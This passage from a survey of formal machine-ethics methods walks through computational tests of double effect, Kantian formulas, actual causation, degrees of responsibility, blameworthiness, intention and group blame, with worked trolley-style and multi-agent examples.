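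The verdict on pulling the lever also changes if the modeller scores deaths but gives survival a value of 0. Pulling then leaves a total of −1 and the goal contains nothing good, so conditions 2 and 5 fail and double effect forbids pulling.

### The closeness problem

Philosophers found this weakness in double effect long before anyone programmed it. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot imagined a party of cave explorers trapped by rising water because a fat man is stuck in the only exit. They could use a stick of dynamite and claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces, and that his death was a side effect. Foot thought the two events were obviously too close together for the principle to separate them, and that its defenders would need a criterion of closeness. The objection is that without one, almost any killing can be described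 as a side effect.

One reply is to treat a harm as part of the means whenever the two are close enough. The original footbridge encoding does this by making "dead on track" a single fact. But it is hard to find a general rule for when to combine facts. A rule that combines them whenever one is certain to follow from the other would be too broad. In the switch case, the man is certain to die once the lever is on the left, and the lever's position is a means to saving the five. Combining these facts would make his death a means as well, so pulling the lever would fail the test.

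Warren Quinn, in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences: The Doctrine of Double Effect* (1989), changed the condition instead. Roughly, he objected to deliberately involving people in something because their involvement serves one's purpose, while foreseeing that it will harm them. A program could implement this by checking whether any fact about a person is a means to the goal and also leads to harm for that person. Pushing would fail in either encoding, because the bystander needs the man's body on the track. Pulling would pass, because the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. The drawback is that the principle no longer depends on whether the agent intended the harm itself, which was its original point.

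A defender of double effect can also accept that the man's death is not a means and forbid pushing on other grounds. In the formal version, only condition 1 could then forbid it, so the verdict depends on the number that the modeller assigns to *push*.

### HERA and Juno

HERA, the Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent, is a Python library that applies such tests to single actions. It uses a model checker on structural causal models in which every variable is true or false. According to Lindner and Bentzen, a user writes a file that lists the actions, background conditions and consequences, and gives a formula for the causes of each consequence. For some principles, the file also includes goals and the people affected. HERA stores each ethical principle as one or more formulas and tests an act by checking whether those formulas hold.

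Juno reimplements HERA in a framework for verifying software agents. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report a problem that arose when Juno's developers used the double-effect test to control a smart home. It is dark and there is a fire. The house can turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate, and they can leave only if they can see. Getting everyone to safety is worth 10, and having the lights on is worth −1 because they use electricity.

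The developers expected the house to turn on the lights and start the evacuation. The double-effect test ruled this out because the lights being on counted as slightly bad and was a means to getting people out. The test forbids using anything bad as a means, no matter how slight it is or how much good it does. In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher published, the lights being on is also an intended consequence of switching them on, so the plan breaks a second rule, against intending anything bad.

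At first, the developers could not agree on how to resolve this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. People need the light to leave but don't need the electricity bill, so the bad fact is no longer a means.

The same change made it permissible to push the man off the bridge. It looks like common sense in one case and an evasion in the other, but the formal definition doesn't distinguish them. Dennis and Fisher use the smart-home example to argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a model's values and causal rules. Each line of the model looked reasonable, and they think many people would have missed the consequence.

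### Automated double effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a logic that can express what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. They argue that first-order logic handles such states badly. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and someone knows that the knife's owner is the killer but doesn't know who the owner is. A program that treats "knows" as an ordinary relation can substitute "Moe" for "the knife's owner" and wrongly conclude that the person knows Moe is the killer.

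In their version of double effect, an action must not be forbidden, its net benefit must exceed a chosen threshold, the agent must intend something good and nothing bad, and the bad effects must not be a means to the good ones. They also propose that the agent should wish it did not have to act, but leave this condition out of the formal version because it would need difficult counterfactual reasoning.

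The program was tested on a switch case and a pushing case, each with two people in danger and one who could die in their place. Each death counted as −1, and the threshold was 0.5. A theorem prover showed that both actions met the conditions on prohibition and intention. Only the push failed the condition on means, so the program forbade it and permitted the switch.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
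| Logical formulas in the description | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check the condition on means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking prohibition and intention took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases together. These times show that the method is practical for about 40 formulas, but they are weak evidence about its speed in larger worlds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems because no procedure can settle every question in first-order logic.

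To check whether a person's death is a means, their program removes every statement that mentions that person, rather than a single effect, and then tests whether the good effect still follows. Their description keeps position and death separate, as in the altered footbridge encoding, but the push still fails the test because removing the victim also removes his body from the track. Switching passes because the trolley turns off the main track whether or not anyone is on the other one.

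This method gives a crude answer to the closeness problem, and it becomes unreliable when the good and bad effects involve the same thing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of breaking a window with a bat. If the program removes the bat and the window, the window doesn't break, but only because there is no window. Similarly, the method would seem to wrongly count a drug's side effects as a means to curing the patient, since removing the patient also removes the cure.

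Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a simpler rule for planning systems. One effect is a means to a second if the first is a precondition of an action that comes before the action producing the second. In an earlier version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues give a counterexample with a tea-serving robot. The robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. Bob's wanting tea is a precondition for serving him, so the rule makes it a means to Alice's having tea. Deleting the effect correctly shows that Bob's wanting tea is not a means, because Alice would still have got hers without it.

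People have to give the program a list of forbidden actions, the value of each effect, the threshold and an account of the agent's intentions. In the trolley tests, the program derived the intention to save the two people from a stated obligation to save them. In general, the values of the effects aren't enough to work out what an agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intended to do it. The principle forbids that car's action and permits the other's, so a program that can observe only a car's movements cannot apply the principle.

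### Treating people as ends

Under Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, one must never treat people merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. Lindner and Bentzen implemented it in HERA. In their definition, an act treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. An act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

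Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating someone as a means, which lead to different verdicts on the switch case. Under the narrower one, a person is treated as a means only if the act affects them through something that helps bring about the goal. Pulling the lever passes this test, because the five would survive even if the man on the side track lived. Under the broader one, a person is treated as a means if a direct consequence of the act affects them. The man then counts as a means, and since saving the five does nothing for him, pulling the lever is impermissible. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice to the modeller. They think the narrower definition is closer to ordinary usage and the broader one perhaps closer to what some people expect of Kantian ethics.

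Under both definitions, a person can count as a means without being harmed. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia. Everyone is better off, but the act is impermissible because Alice's happiness is not one of Bob's goals. It becomes permissible if he makes her happiness a goal too. The test can also be more lenient than double effect. It allows Bob to have a leg amputated to save his life, since he benefits from the goal, while strict double effect forbids using the loss of the leg as a means.

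The man on the footbridge would count as a means even if his position and his death were modelled as separate facts, provided the modeller records that the push affects him. This resembles Quinn's reply to the closeness objection, because the test depends on whether the plan uses the person, not on which fact represents the harm.

The modeller has to list the agent's goals, everyone who matters morally, and which actions and consequences help or harm each of them. The verdict depends heavily on the list of goals, as the flowers example shows. Lindner and Bentzen had more trouble with two of Kant's examples. The basic test permits Bob to let Alice drown, because ignoring her doesn't use her, so they added a rule to choose the permissible act whose goals benefit the most people. They could not represent Kant's objection to wasting one's talents.

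### Universal laws

Under Kant's formula of universal law, one should act only on a maxim that one can will to become a universal law. A maxim is a personal rule of the form "I will do this act for that purpose". *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns this into a logical test. The program first turns the maxim into a universal law by replacing its particular people and things with variables, so that everyone with the same purpose performs the same kind of act. It then assumes that the agent wills both this law and the original maxim. If the two assumptions lead to a contradiction, the act is impermissible for that purpose.

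In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers promising Jan to repay a loan, without intending to. The universal law is that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. The program also needs three facts about the world: someone else wants travel money, a promise gets money only if the other person believes it, and people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. In a world with the universal law, nobody believes promises, so Karli's promise won't get her the money. This contradicts what she assumes in acting on her maxim, which is that the promise will work.

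Under the third fact as written, a single false promise is enough to stop everyone believing promises. Karli's promise to Jan therefore produces the contradiction even without the universal law. Olson acknowledges that real promising survives occasional breaches, and that the logic would need words such as "few" and "most" to represent this. Until it has them, the example doesn't show that universalising the maxim is what makes the promise wrong.

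Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against never helping others. The proof about helping relies on the premise that every rational agent needs help to stay alive. If Karli willed that everyone who wanted leisure refuse to help, she would be willing a world in which she was dead, but she can't will anything unless she is alive.

The method needs no list of forbidden acts, and it distinguishes acts by their purpose. The test permits a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save the patient's life, because cutting would still save lives if every surgeon did it. People still have to supply the facts about the world and describe the act. Olson says the test may permit the murder if the maxim accurately describes it as destroying a collection of cells. He adds that choosing the right description probably requires moral judgement, so the method reduces but may not remove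 the need for human moral intuition.

### Giving reasons for a verdict

A program that applies an explicit principle can report which part of the principle determined the verdict. The footbridge push fails the double-effect test both because pushing is bad in itself and because the man's death is a means to the goal. Two tests can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. The push fails the deontological test because of the kind of act it is, and it fails the do-no-harm test because it causes a death.

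*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes how to generate such reasons. Suppose the program applies the deontological test to a plan with three actions, and the second and third are bad. The badness of the second action is a sufficient reason for the plan to fail, because one bad action is enough. But replacing only that action would not make the plan permissible, since the third is also bad. The program therefore finds the smallest set of facts that covers every sufficient reason. Here the set contains the badness of both actions, so the user can see that both need replacing.

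Users can also ask why the plan does one thing rather than another. For a question such as "Why refrain from pulling the lever, rather than pulling it?", the program requires the lever to move and searches for a new plan that satisfies the ethical principle. If no such plan exists, it drops the principle, finds a plan that pulls the lever, and explains why that plan is impermissible. The user can then repeat the question under a different principle.

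The accuracy of the explanations depends on the causal test. Krarup and colleagues use a simpler test than the counterfactual one. They count a plan as causing a bad fact if the fact is true at the end and is listed as an effect of one of the plan's actions. This works in their trolley encoding, where pulling the lever directly produces the fact that one person will die. In the encoding by Lindner and colleagues, the death is an effect of the tram's movement, so pulling the lever would count as causing no harm under the simpler test. The simpler test does better with the poisoned man, since his death is listed as an effect of the shot.

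Krarup and colleagues also tested whether people understood the explanations. They recruited 300 participants online and analysed the answers of the 245 who took between 3 and 30 minutes. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the switch case with a reason based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Three of the six versions of the explanation also gave a reason for the verdict on the alternative. Participants then rated how likely the robot was to make various judgements about the footbridge case, regardless of their own views.

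Participants who read a utilitarian reason thought the robot significantly more likely to approve of pushing than participants who read either of the other reasons. The robot permitted pulling the lever in both the utilitarian and deontological versions, so participants who saw these versions could not have relied on the verdict alone. Explaining the alternative as well made no statistically significant difference.

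Participants who read the shorter deontological explanation learned only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. The longer version added that doing nothing is not inherently bad either. To predict that the robot would object to pushing a man off a bridge, both groups had to assume that it considered this inherently bad, which neither version mentioned. If the modeller had set the value of *push* to 0, neither explanation of the switch case would have changed, but the participants' prediction would have been wrong.

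## Measuring intention, responsibility and blame

A permissibility test judges an agent's action but doesn't determine what the agent deserves. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug and the patient dies of a reaction to it. When the do-no-harm test reruns the plan without the prescription, the patient lives, so the test returns "impermissible". It would return the same verdict whether the doctor could not have known about the reaction, had not bothered to read the warning, or wanted the patient dead. The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it can't measure degrees of blame.

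Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner divide moral responsibility into three parts: whether the act caused the outcome, how blameworthy the agent is for it, and whether the agent intended it. They report the parts separately because it isn't clear how blame and intention should combine. Causation depends on what actually happened, while blameworthiness, as they define it, depends only on what was likely beforehand. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian therefore gets the same blameworthiness score as one who by luck doesn't. They cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely from the agent's state of mind, but also consider the actual harm when they decide on punishment.

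### Finding the actual cause

The simple counterfactual test removes an act and checks whether the outcome still happens. It fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate, so the bottle would have broken even if Suzy had done nothing, and the test wrongly rules out her throw as a cause.

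Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a test that deals with this by keeping some of the facts fixed. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* = *x* and φ both happened.
2. There is another value *x*′, and a set *W* of other variables, such that φ would not have happened if *X* had been *x*′ and the variables in *W* had kept their actual values.
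3. No smaller part of *X* = *x* meets the first two conditions.

The third condition removes irrelevant extras. Without it, dropping a lit match and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire.

To apply the test to the bottle, the modeller needs variables for who throws (*ST* for Suzy, *BT* for Billy), for whose rock hits the intact bottle (*SH* and *BH*), and for whether the bottle shatters (*BS*). Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws and hers has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. When both children throw, *SH* is 1 and *BH* is 0. If the program keeps *BH* at 0 and changes *ST* to 0, the bottle does not shatter, so Suzy's throw caused it to shatter. If the program changes *BT* to 0 instead, the bottle still shatters, whichever other variables keep their actual values, so Billy's throw was not a cause.

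A model with only *ST*, *BT* and *BS* can't identify which child was the cause, because it treats their throws identically. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, concludes that the model needs a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the real cause. He compares this variable to court evidence about which side a bullet entered from. In a simulation, this information is usually available because the program can record every collision.

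The same method handles the man who is shot when he is already dying of poison, a case that the do-no-harm test can miss. The modeller adds a variable for whether the poison kills him. Its actual value is 0, because the bullet killed him first. With the variable held at 0, he would have lived if nobody had shot him, so the shot caused his death.

Omissions are harder to handle because the test can count too many of them as causes. If the doctor assigned to Billy forgets to treat him, the omission is a cause of his still being ill the next day. But if the model also has a variable for each of the hospital's 99 other doctors, their omissions pass the test too, because any of them could have treated him. Halpern describes a refinement that ranks possible worlds by how normal they are and lets the program consider only worlds at least as normal as the actual one. It is normal for the assigned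 doctor to treat Billy but not for a doctor from another ward to do so, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. Halpern acknowledges that a modeller can make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ranking.

### Degrees of responsibility

Causation is all or nothing, so it can't express the idea that one person out of many contributed only a little. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility. It is 0 if the act was not a cause, and otherwise

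degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this act alone. The measure uses an earlier version of the Halpern–Pearl test, in which the program may also give other variables values that they did not actually have, subject to restrictions that still exclude Billy.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Any of the six could have reversed the result by voting the other way, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one voter's choice matters, so *k* is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the unanimous one, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

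Halpern calls the definition naive and gives cases where it seems wrong. Suppose one person controls eight votes and another controls three, and all eleven go to the winner. If nobody can split a block of votes, the smaller voter never makes a difference, so their degree is 0. If splitting is possible, the smaller voter becomes decisive once the larger one splits 4–4, which is one change, so the degree is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger one had a thousand. One alternative is to use the fraction of possible changes that make someone decisive. Three of the eight other ways to cast the larger block make the smaller voter decisive, so the degree is 3/8.

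Chockler and Halpern also defined a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility across all the situations the agent considers possible. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which rifle has the only live bullet. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each of them has a degree of blame of 1/10, since that was his chance of being the killer.

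### Degree of blameworthiness

The marksmen's scores do not depend on what else they could have done or what it would have cost them. If each faced execution for refusing to fire, each would still have a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add both considerations. They start from an epistemic state, which consists of probabilities over causal settings and a utility function that gives the value of each possible result to the agent. For an act *a*, an alternative *a*′ and a bad outcome φ, the first step is to compute how much more likely the act made the outcome:

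δ(*a*, *a*′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a*′))

The program then reduces this number if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

*db*(*a*, *a*′, φ) = δ(*a*, *a*′, φ) × [*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*

Here *c* is the expected cost of an action and *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest value of *db* over all the alternatives.

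In their lever example from earlier, five people die whatever the agent does, but pulling the lever cuts a sixth person's chance of death to 0.2. Suppose he does nothing. For the five deaths, δ is 1 − 1 = 0, so he is not blameworthy for them. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If pulling the lever costs nothing, that is also his degree of blameworthiness. Now suppose, for illustration, that pulling it costs him 2 (perhaps he would injure his hand) and that *N* is 10. The result is

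0.8 × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.64

Suppose he could also have shouted a warning, at no cost, and that this would have cut the sixth person's chance of death to 0.5. His blameworthiness relative to shouting is 0.5. Since 0.64 is higher, his overall blameworthiness stays at 0.64.

The choice of *N* determines how much personal sacrifice counts as an excuse. Without the option of shouting, the same agent would score about 0.27 if *N* were 3 and about 0.78 if it were 100, so a judge that reported blame only above 0.5 would blame him only in the second case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect *N* to vary with the situation but don't give a method for setting it. In their own example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Most people wouldn't blame Bob for refusing, but the formula gives that result only if *N* is close to the cost of his death.

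The modeller also decides what counts as a cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have in mind features of the action itself, such as effort, danger and emotional strain. The bystander who pulls the lever in the ordinary switch case is then fully blameworthy for the death of the man on the side track, because he would certainly have lived if she had done nothing, and doing nothing was no harder than pulling. If the modeller instead counted each death as a cost of 1, doing nothing would cost 4 more than pulling. With *N* = 10, her blameworthiness would fall from 1 to 0.6.

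A score of 1 seems harsh for someone who saved four lives on balance. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that their "blameworthy" may be closer to what others mean by "responsible". The score applies to one outcome at a time, not to the whole act.

### Intention

The bystander at the switch did not want anyone to die, but the blameworthiness score does not reflect this, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. An agent intends an action if it had at least one other option and none had a higher expected utility. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome was its reason for acting, so that it would no longer have that reason if the outcome were guaranteed by other means.

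Let EU be expected utility, and let REF(*a*) be a reference set of alternatives to the act *a*. The program looks for a set of variables *O* such that, for some *a*′ in REF(*a*),

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, with *O* fixed at the values *a* would give it)

and no smaller set has this property. The agent intends to affect every variable in such a set. The agent intends a particular value of those variables if it considers that value possible and no other possible value has a higher expected utility. This last condition covers a surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation. He meant to affect whether the patient lived, but he did not intend the death.

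The definition uses sets because people can have more than one sufficient reason to act. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he wants them both dead. Guaranteeing either death alone would not stop him, because he would still plant the bomb to cause the other. If each variable were tested separately, he would therefore count as intending neither death. Guaranteeing both deaths would stop him, so both variables belong to the smallest set and he intended both.

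In the switch case, suppose the bystander gives each death a utility of −1 and the effort of pulling the lever −0.1. Pulling has a utility of −1.1 and doing nothing has −5. If the five were guaranteed to survive, doing nothing would have a utility of 0 and she would not pull the lever, so she intends to save them. If the man were guaranteed to die instead, doing nothing would leave six people dead, for a utility of −6. She would still pull the lever, so she does not intend his death.

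In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, so the diverted trolley would kill them if the body of the man on the side track did not stop it. If the model has one variable for the man's death and an equation that makes the trolley stop when he dies, guaranteeing his death also guarantees that the five survive. Doing nothing then has a utility of −1, slightly better than pulling the lever, so the bystander intends his death.

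| Case | What the program guarantees | Utility of doing nothing (pulling is −1.1) | Does she intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The five survive | 0 | Yes |
| Switch | The man dies | −6 | No |
| Loop, with one variable for hit and death | The man dies | −1 | Yes |
| Loop, with separate variables | The trolley hits the man | −1 | Yes |
| Loop, with separate variables | The man dies | −6 | No |

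Her blameworthiness for the man's death is 1 in all of these models, because he dies if she pulls the lever and lives if she doesn't. Only the finding about intention matches the common view that pulling the lever is less acceptable in the loop case.

That finding depends on the encoding, as the last two rows show. This is the closeness problem that arose for double effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable if the agent can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. This gives the modeller a reason to choose one encoding, but the modeller has to know how the agent pictured the situation.

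The intentions the program infers also depend on which alternatives the modeller includes in the reference set. In another of their examples, an agent can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Each life saved adds 10 to the utility, any rescue subtracts 1 for time and trouble, and saving Tom and Jim subtracts another 10.5 because it would ruin a pair of new shoes. The utilities are 8.5, 9 and 0, so the agent saves George. If the reference set contains only the option of doing nothing, the program infers that he intended to save George. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, the program infers that he intended to protect his shoes as well.

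### Praise

Reversing the sign of the blame formula would give agents too much praise. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, Bob would get full credit for Tom's survival because Bob could have shot him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a good act only with a default, usually doing nothing. They also require the agent to have intended the good outcome, and they raise the score when the act required a sacrifice. If a smaller sacrifice could have achieved at least as much, they base the score on that one, so that an agent earns no extra credit for wasted effort.

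The score is meant to stay between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't ensure this. It multiplies the unused part of the scale, 1 − δ, by (*M* + extra cost) / *M*, where *M* plays the role of *N*. With δ = 0.5, *M* = 10 and an extra cost of 2, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1. Multiplying by the extra cost divided by *M* instead gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and keeps the score below 1 as long as the extra cost is less than *M*.

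### Whose beliefs to use

The formulas accept any set of probabilities, but the agent's own are often the wrong ones to use. A man who has drunk several beers may believe that he can drive safely. If the program uses his beliefs, his blameworthiness for running someone over will be close to 0. The same is true of a doctor who believes a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings. In both cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the person should have had.

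According to Halpern, different legal theories judge an agent by what it believed before acting, what it should have believed, or what it believes afterwards. A judge in a simulation may be able to read the agent's actual beliefs before and after the act from its memory. What the agent should have believed depends on a standard of reasonable care, such as how many warnings a doctor must read, which the modeller has to supply.

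An example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969) shows how much a blameworthiness score can depend on whether the program uses the agent's own beliefs. Black wants Smith dead and will persuade Jones to shoot Smith if Jones doesn't poison him. Jones poisons Smith without any prompting. If the probabilities make it certain that Black would have succeeded, Smith dies whatever Jones does, so Jones's score is 0, even though he caused the death and intended it. If Black had a 0.9 chance of success, the score is 0.1. But if the program uses Jones's own beliefs and Jones has never heard of Black, the score is 1, because Jones expects Smith to live unless poisoned.

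Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the score of 0 reasonable. They compare Jones to a voter whose candidate the army would have installed anyway, and add that in real life such backup plans are never certain to work. Frankfurt, however, concluded from his example that people can be responsible for something they could not have avoided. If he is right, a measure based on avoidability misses something, at least when the judge uses the true probabilities.

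### Groups

Backup causes are common when many people act at once. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and they all overfish. One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine others overfish. If each fisherman gives that a probability of 0.001, each one's blameworthiness is at most 0.001, and the 100 scores add up to at most 0.1. Their beliefs were also reasonable, since their prediction came true.

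Friedenberg and Halpern first compute a score for the group. They compare the probability of the bad outcome with what it would have been if the group had coordinated, and treat the cost of coordination as the mitigating factor. The fishermen might have lobbied for a legal limit or paid for sensors to monitor catches. The group's blameworthiness is low if they had no common language, because this cost would have been very high, but it is high if a meeting would have been enough.

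They then divide the group's score among its members with the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory. Each member's share is the average amount they add to the score when members join the group one at a time, taken over every possible order. If the group's score is 0.9 and the fishermen are all alike, each receives 0.009, which is nine times more than the individual formula gave but still very little. Because the shares must add up to the group's score, each person's share shrinks as the group grows. Anyone who thinks that joining a larger crowd is no excuse will object to this.

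The method needs an estimate of what coordination would have cost. Friedenberg and Halpern concede that a full model of how people come to cooperate may be impossible to build, so they let the modeller assign costs directly to the possible results of cooperation. They also limit each agent to a single action and leave plans with several actions to later work.

### Several agents acting over time

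*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to games in which several agents act at once, the results are partly random, and play can continue over many steps. In one example, two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in snow and will collide unless at least one stops. If they brake, the first fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, but neither brakes and they crash.

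If the second vehicle's choice is taken as given, braking would have cut the first vehicle's chance of a crash from 1 to 0.2, a difference of 0.8. If the second had braked, the first could have cut the chance from 0.6 to 0.12, a difference of 0.48. The Shapley value is the average of the two:

first vehicle: ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.48 = 0.64

second vehicle: ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.08 = 0.24

The total is 0.88 rather than 1 because a crash had a probability of 0.12 even if both vehicles had braked. The first vehicle receives a larger share because it was better able to stop. This is sensible if both reached the junction through no fault of their own. But if the second was sliding because it had been going too fast, a model that starts at the junction gives it a smaller share because of its own earlier recklessness. Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility, though they hope their method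 will contribute to it.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a real accident that raises a similar problem. A man braked at a yellow light, and the heavy lorry behind hit his car. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision by braking. Under the paper's counterfactual definition, an agent is responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome, so the lorry driver is not responsible. The car driver is responsible if driving on would have avoided the crash. A model that started earlier could include the lorry driver's choice of how closely to follow, which might make him responsible too.

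These calculations assume that the judge knows each agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. A judge with only a record of behaviour may have to consider several possible policies. If it picks just one that fits the record, it may blame an agent too much. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes giving each agent the lowest Shapley share it would receive under any plausible policy. If an agent's share could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, it receives 0.2. Protecting agents in this way may leave some of the blame unassigned.

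*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) uses blame to help an agent choose a plan before anyone acts. It expresses values in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually", and ranks them by importance. An agent is actively blameworthy for violating a value if its plan guarantees the violation whatever the other agents do, and some joint plan would have avoided it. It is passively blameworthy if the others could act in a way that leads to a violation under its plan but not under another plan it could have chosen.

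Their simplest example is a group of agents with a bin to empty. An optimistic agent, which compares plans by their best possible results, ranks emptying the bin and doing nothing equally, because someone else might empty it. But an agent that does nothing is passively blameworthy if the bin stays full, which gives it a reason to act. It is not actively blameworthy, because the others could still have emptied the bin.

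In a second example, a robot called Rob shares out toys between Adam and Beth under a rule that nobody may take a toy from someone else. Comparing plans by their worst results, as a pessimistic agent does, doesn't help Rob, because Beth might break the rule whatever he does. The responsibility test does help, because it makes Rob blameworthy for a breach if he takes a toy himself, but not if Beth does.

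A judge would have to adapt the passive test before using it on a finished simulation. Grandi and colleagues consider everything the other agents might do, so leaving the bin full counts against an agent even if someone else later empties it. After the run, the judge can use what the others actually did instead. The test also gives no degrees of blame. It assumes that all agents share the same values and have perfect information, and that the same actions always have the same results.

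### Learning a blame model from data

All these methods need probabilities and utilities, which are laborious to write by hand for a large world. Hammond and Belle's *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents a system that learns them from records of decisions and then applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. When the records don't include utilities, the system infers them by assuming that people choose an option more often when its expected result is better.

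Hammond and Belle tested the system on synthetic data about lung cancer treatment, records of more than 1,000 people playing a management game, and their own survey about trolley problems. In the medical data, an invasive chest examination raised the risk of dying during diagnosis. As expected, the system assigned no blame for such a death to a doctor who had skipped the examination. For patients whose cancer had not spread, relying on a scan alone scored 0.013 and relying on the more accurate examination scored 0.000, because a false positive from the scan could lead to the wrong treatment.

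The management game cast doubt on the assumption about utilities, because players did not clearly prefer the strategies that made them happier. Hammond and Belle suggest that the players may not have had time to learn which strategies worked, or may have described their strategies inaccurately. The assumption also raises a moral problem. If most doctors in the data skip a tedious safety check, the system will infer that skipping it is worth more than doing it, and will use that value to assign blame even though the habit is itself blameworthy.

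In the trolley survey, flipping the switch saved the people on the main track with probability 0.6, and participants could also save everyone by jumping in front of the train. Hammond and Belle considered a case with five people on the main track and one on the side track. Flipping the switch received no blame for the five deaths when compared with doing nothing, but it received blame of 0.307 when compared with all the options, because the agent could have jumped.

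The survey's probabilities make δ about 0.4 for that comparison, so taking the agent's own death into account reduced the blame by only about a quarter. Few people would blame someone for not jumping. The score depends on *N* and on the cost function. Hammond and Belle set *N* at 1.1 times the highest expected utility of any action in their model, and their cost function counts every outcome with a utility, including other people's deaths. They checked that blame was zero where it should be and higher where it should be higher, but they doubt that anyone could tell whether a score such as 0.307 is correct without an extensive survey of human opinion.

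## Choosing a moral standard when standards conflict

The tests for permissibility can disagree about the same facts, as the utilitarian and do-no-harm tests do about pushing the man off the footbridge. A developer can handle this in at least four ways: fix a single principle in advance, include several principles and rank them, have the program apply the standard of the agent it is judging, or have it report every verdict with the principle behind it and leave the decision to the reader.

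### From beliefs to a rightful act

Cointe and colleagues designed a judgement process that can rank principles and can also borrow another agent's standard. It has four steps.

1. **Awareness.** The program turns the state of the world into a set of beliefs and a set of desires.
2. **Evaluation.** It compares the beliefs with the conditions of each action to find out which actions are possible. It also finds the desirable actions, which are those the agent wants to do for their own sake and those that would bring about something the agent wants.
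3. **Goodness.** It works out which actions are moral. A "value support" links an action in a certain situation to a value, so that giving to a poor person counts as generous. A moral rule then attaches a label such as "moral" or "immoral" to a value or an action.
4. **Rightness.** Each ethical principle returns true or false for each action, given what is possible, desirable and moral. A ranking of the principles then picks out the rightful action.

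The goodness step contains what Cointe and colleagues call a theory of the good, and the rightness step contains a theory of the right. They separate the two because an act can be bad by someone's moral rules and still be acceptable overall. In their example, a starving orphan steals an apple, and the program can record both that stealing is immoral and that it is right in this case. They put rules against particular acts, such as "killing a human is immoral", in the theory of the good, although many philosophers would put them in the theory of the right.

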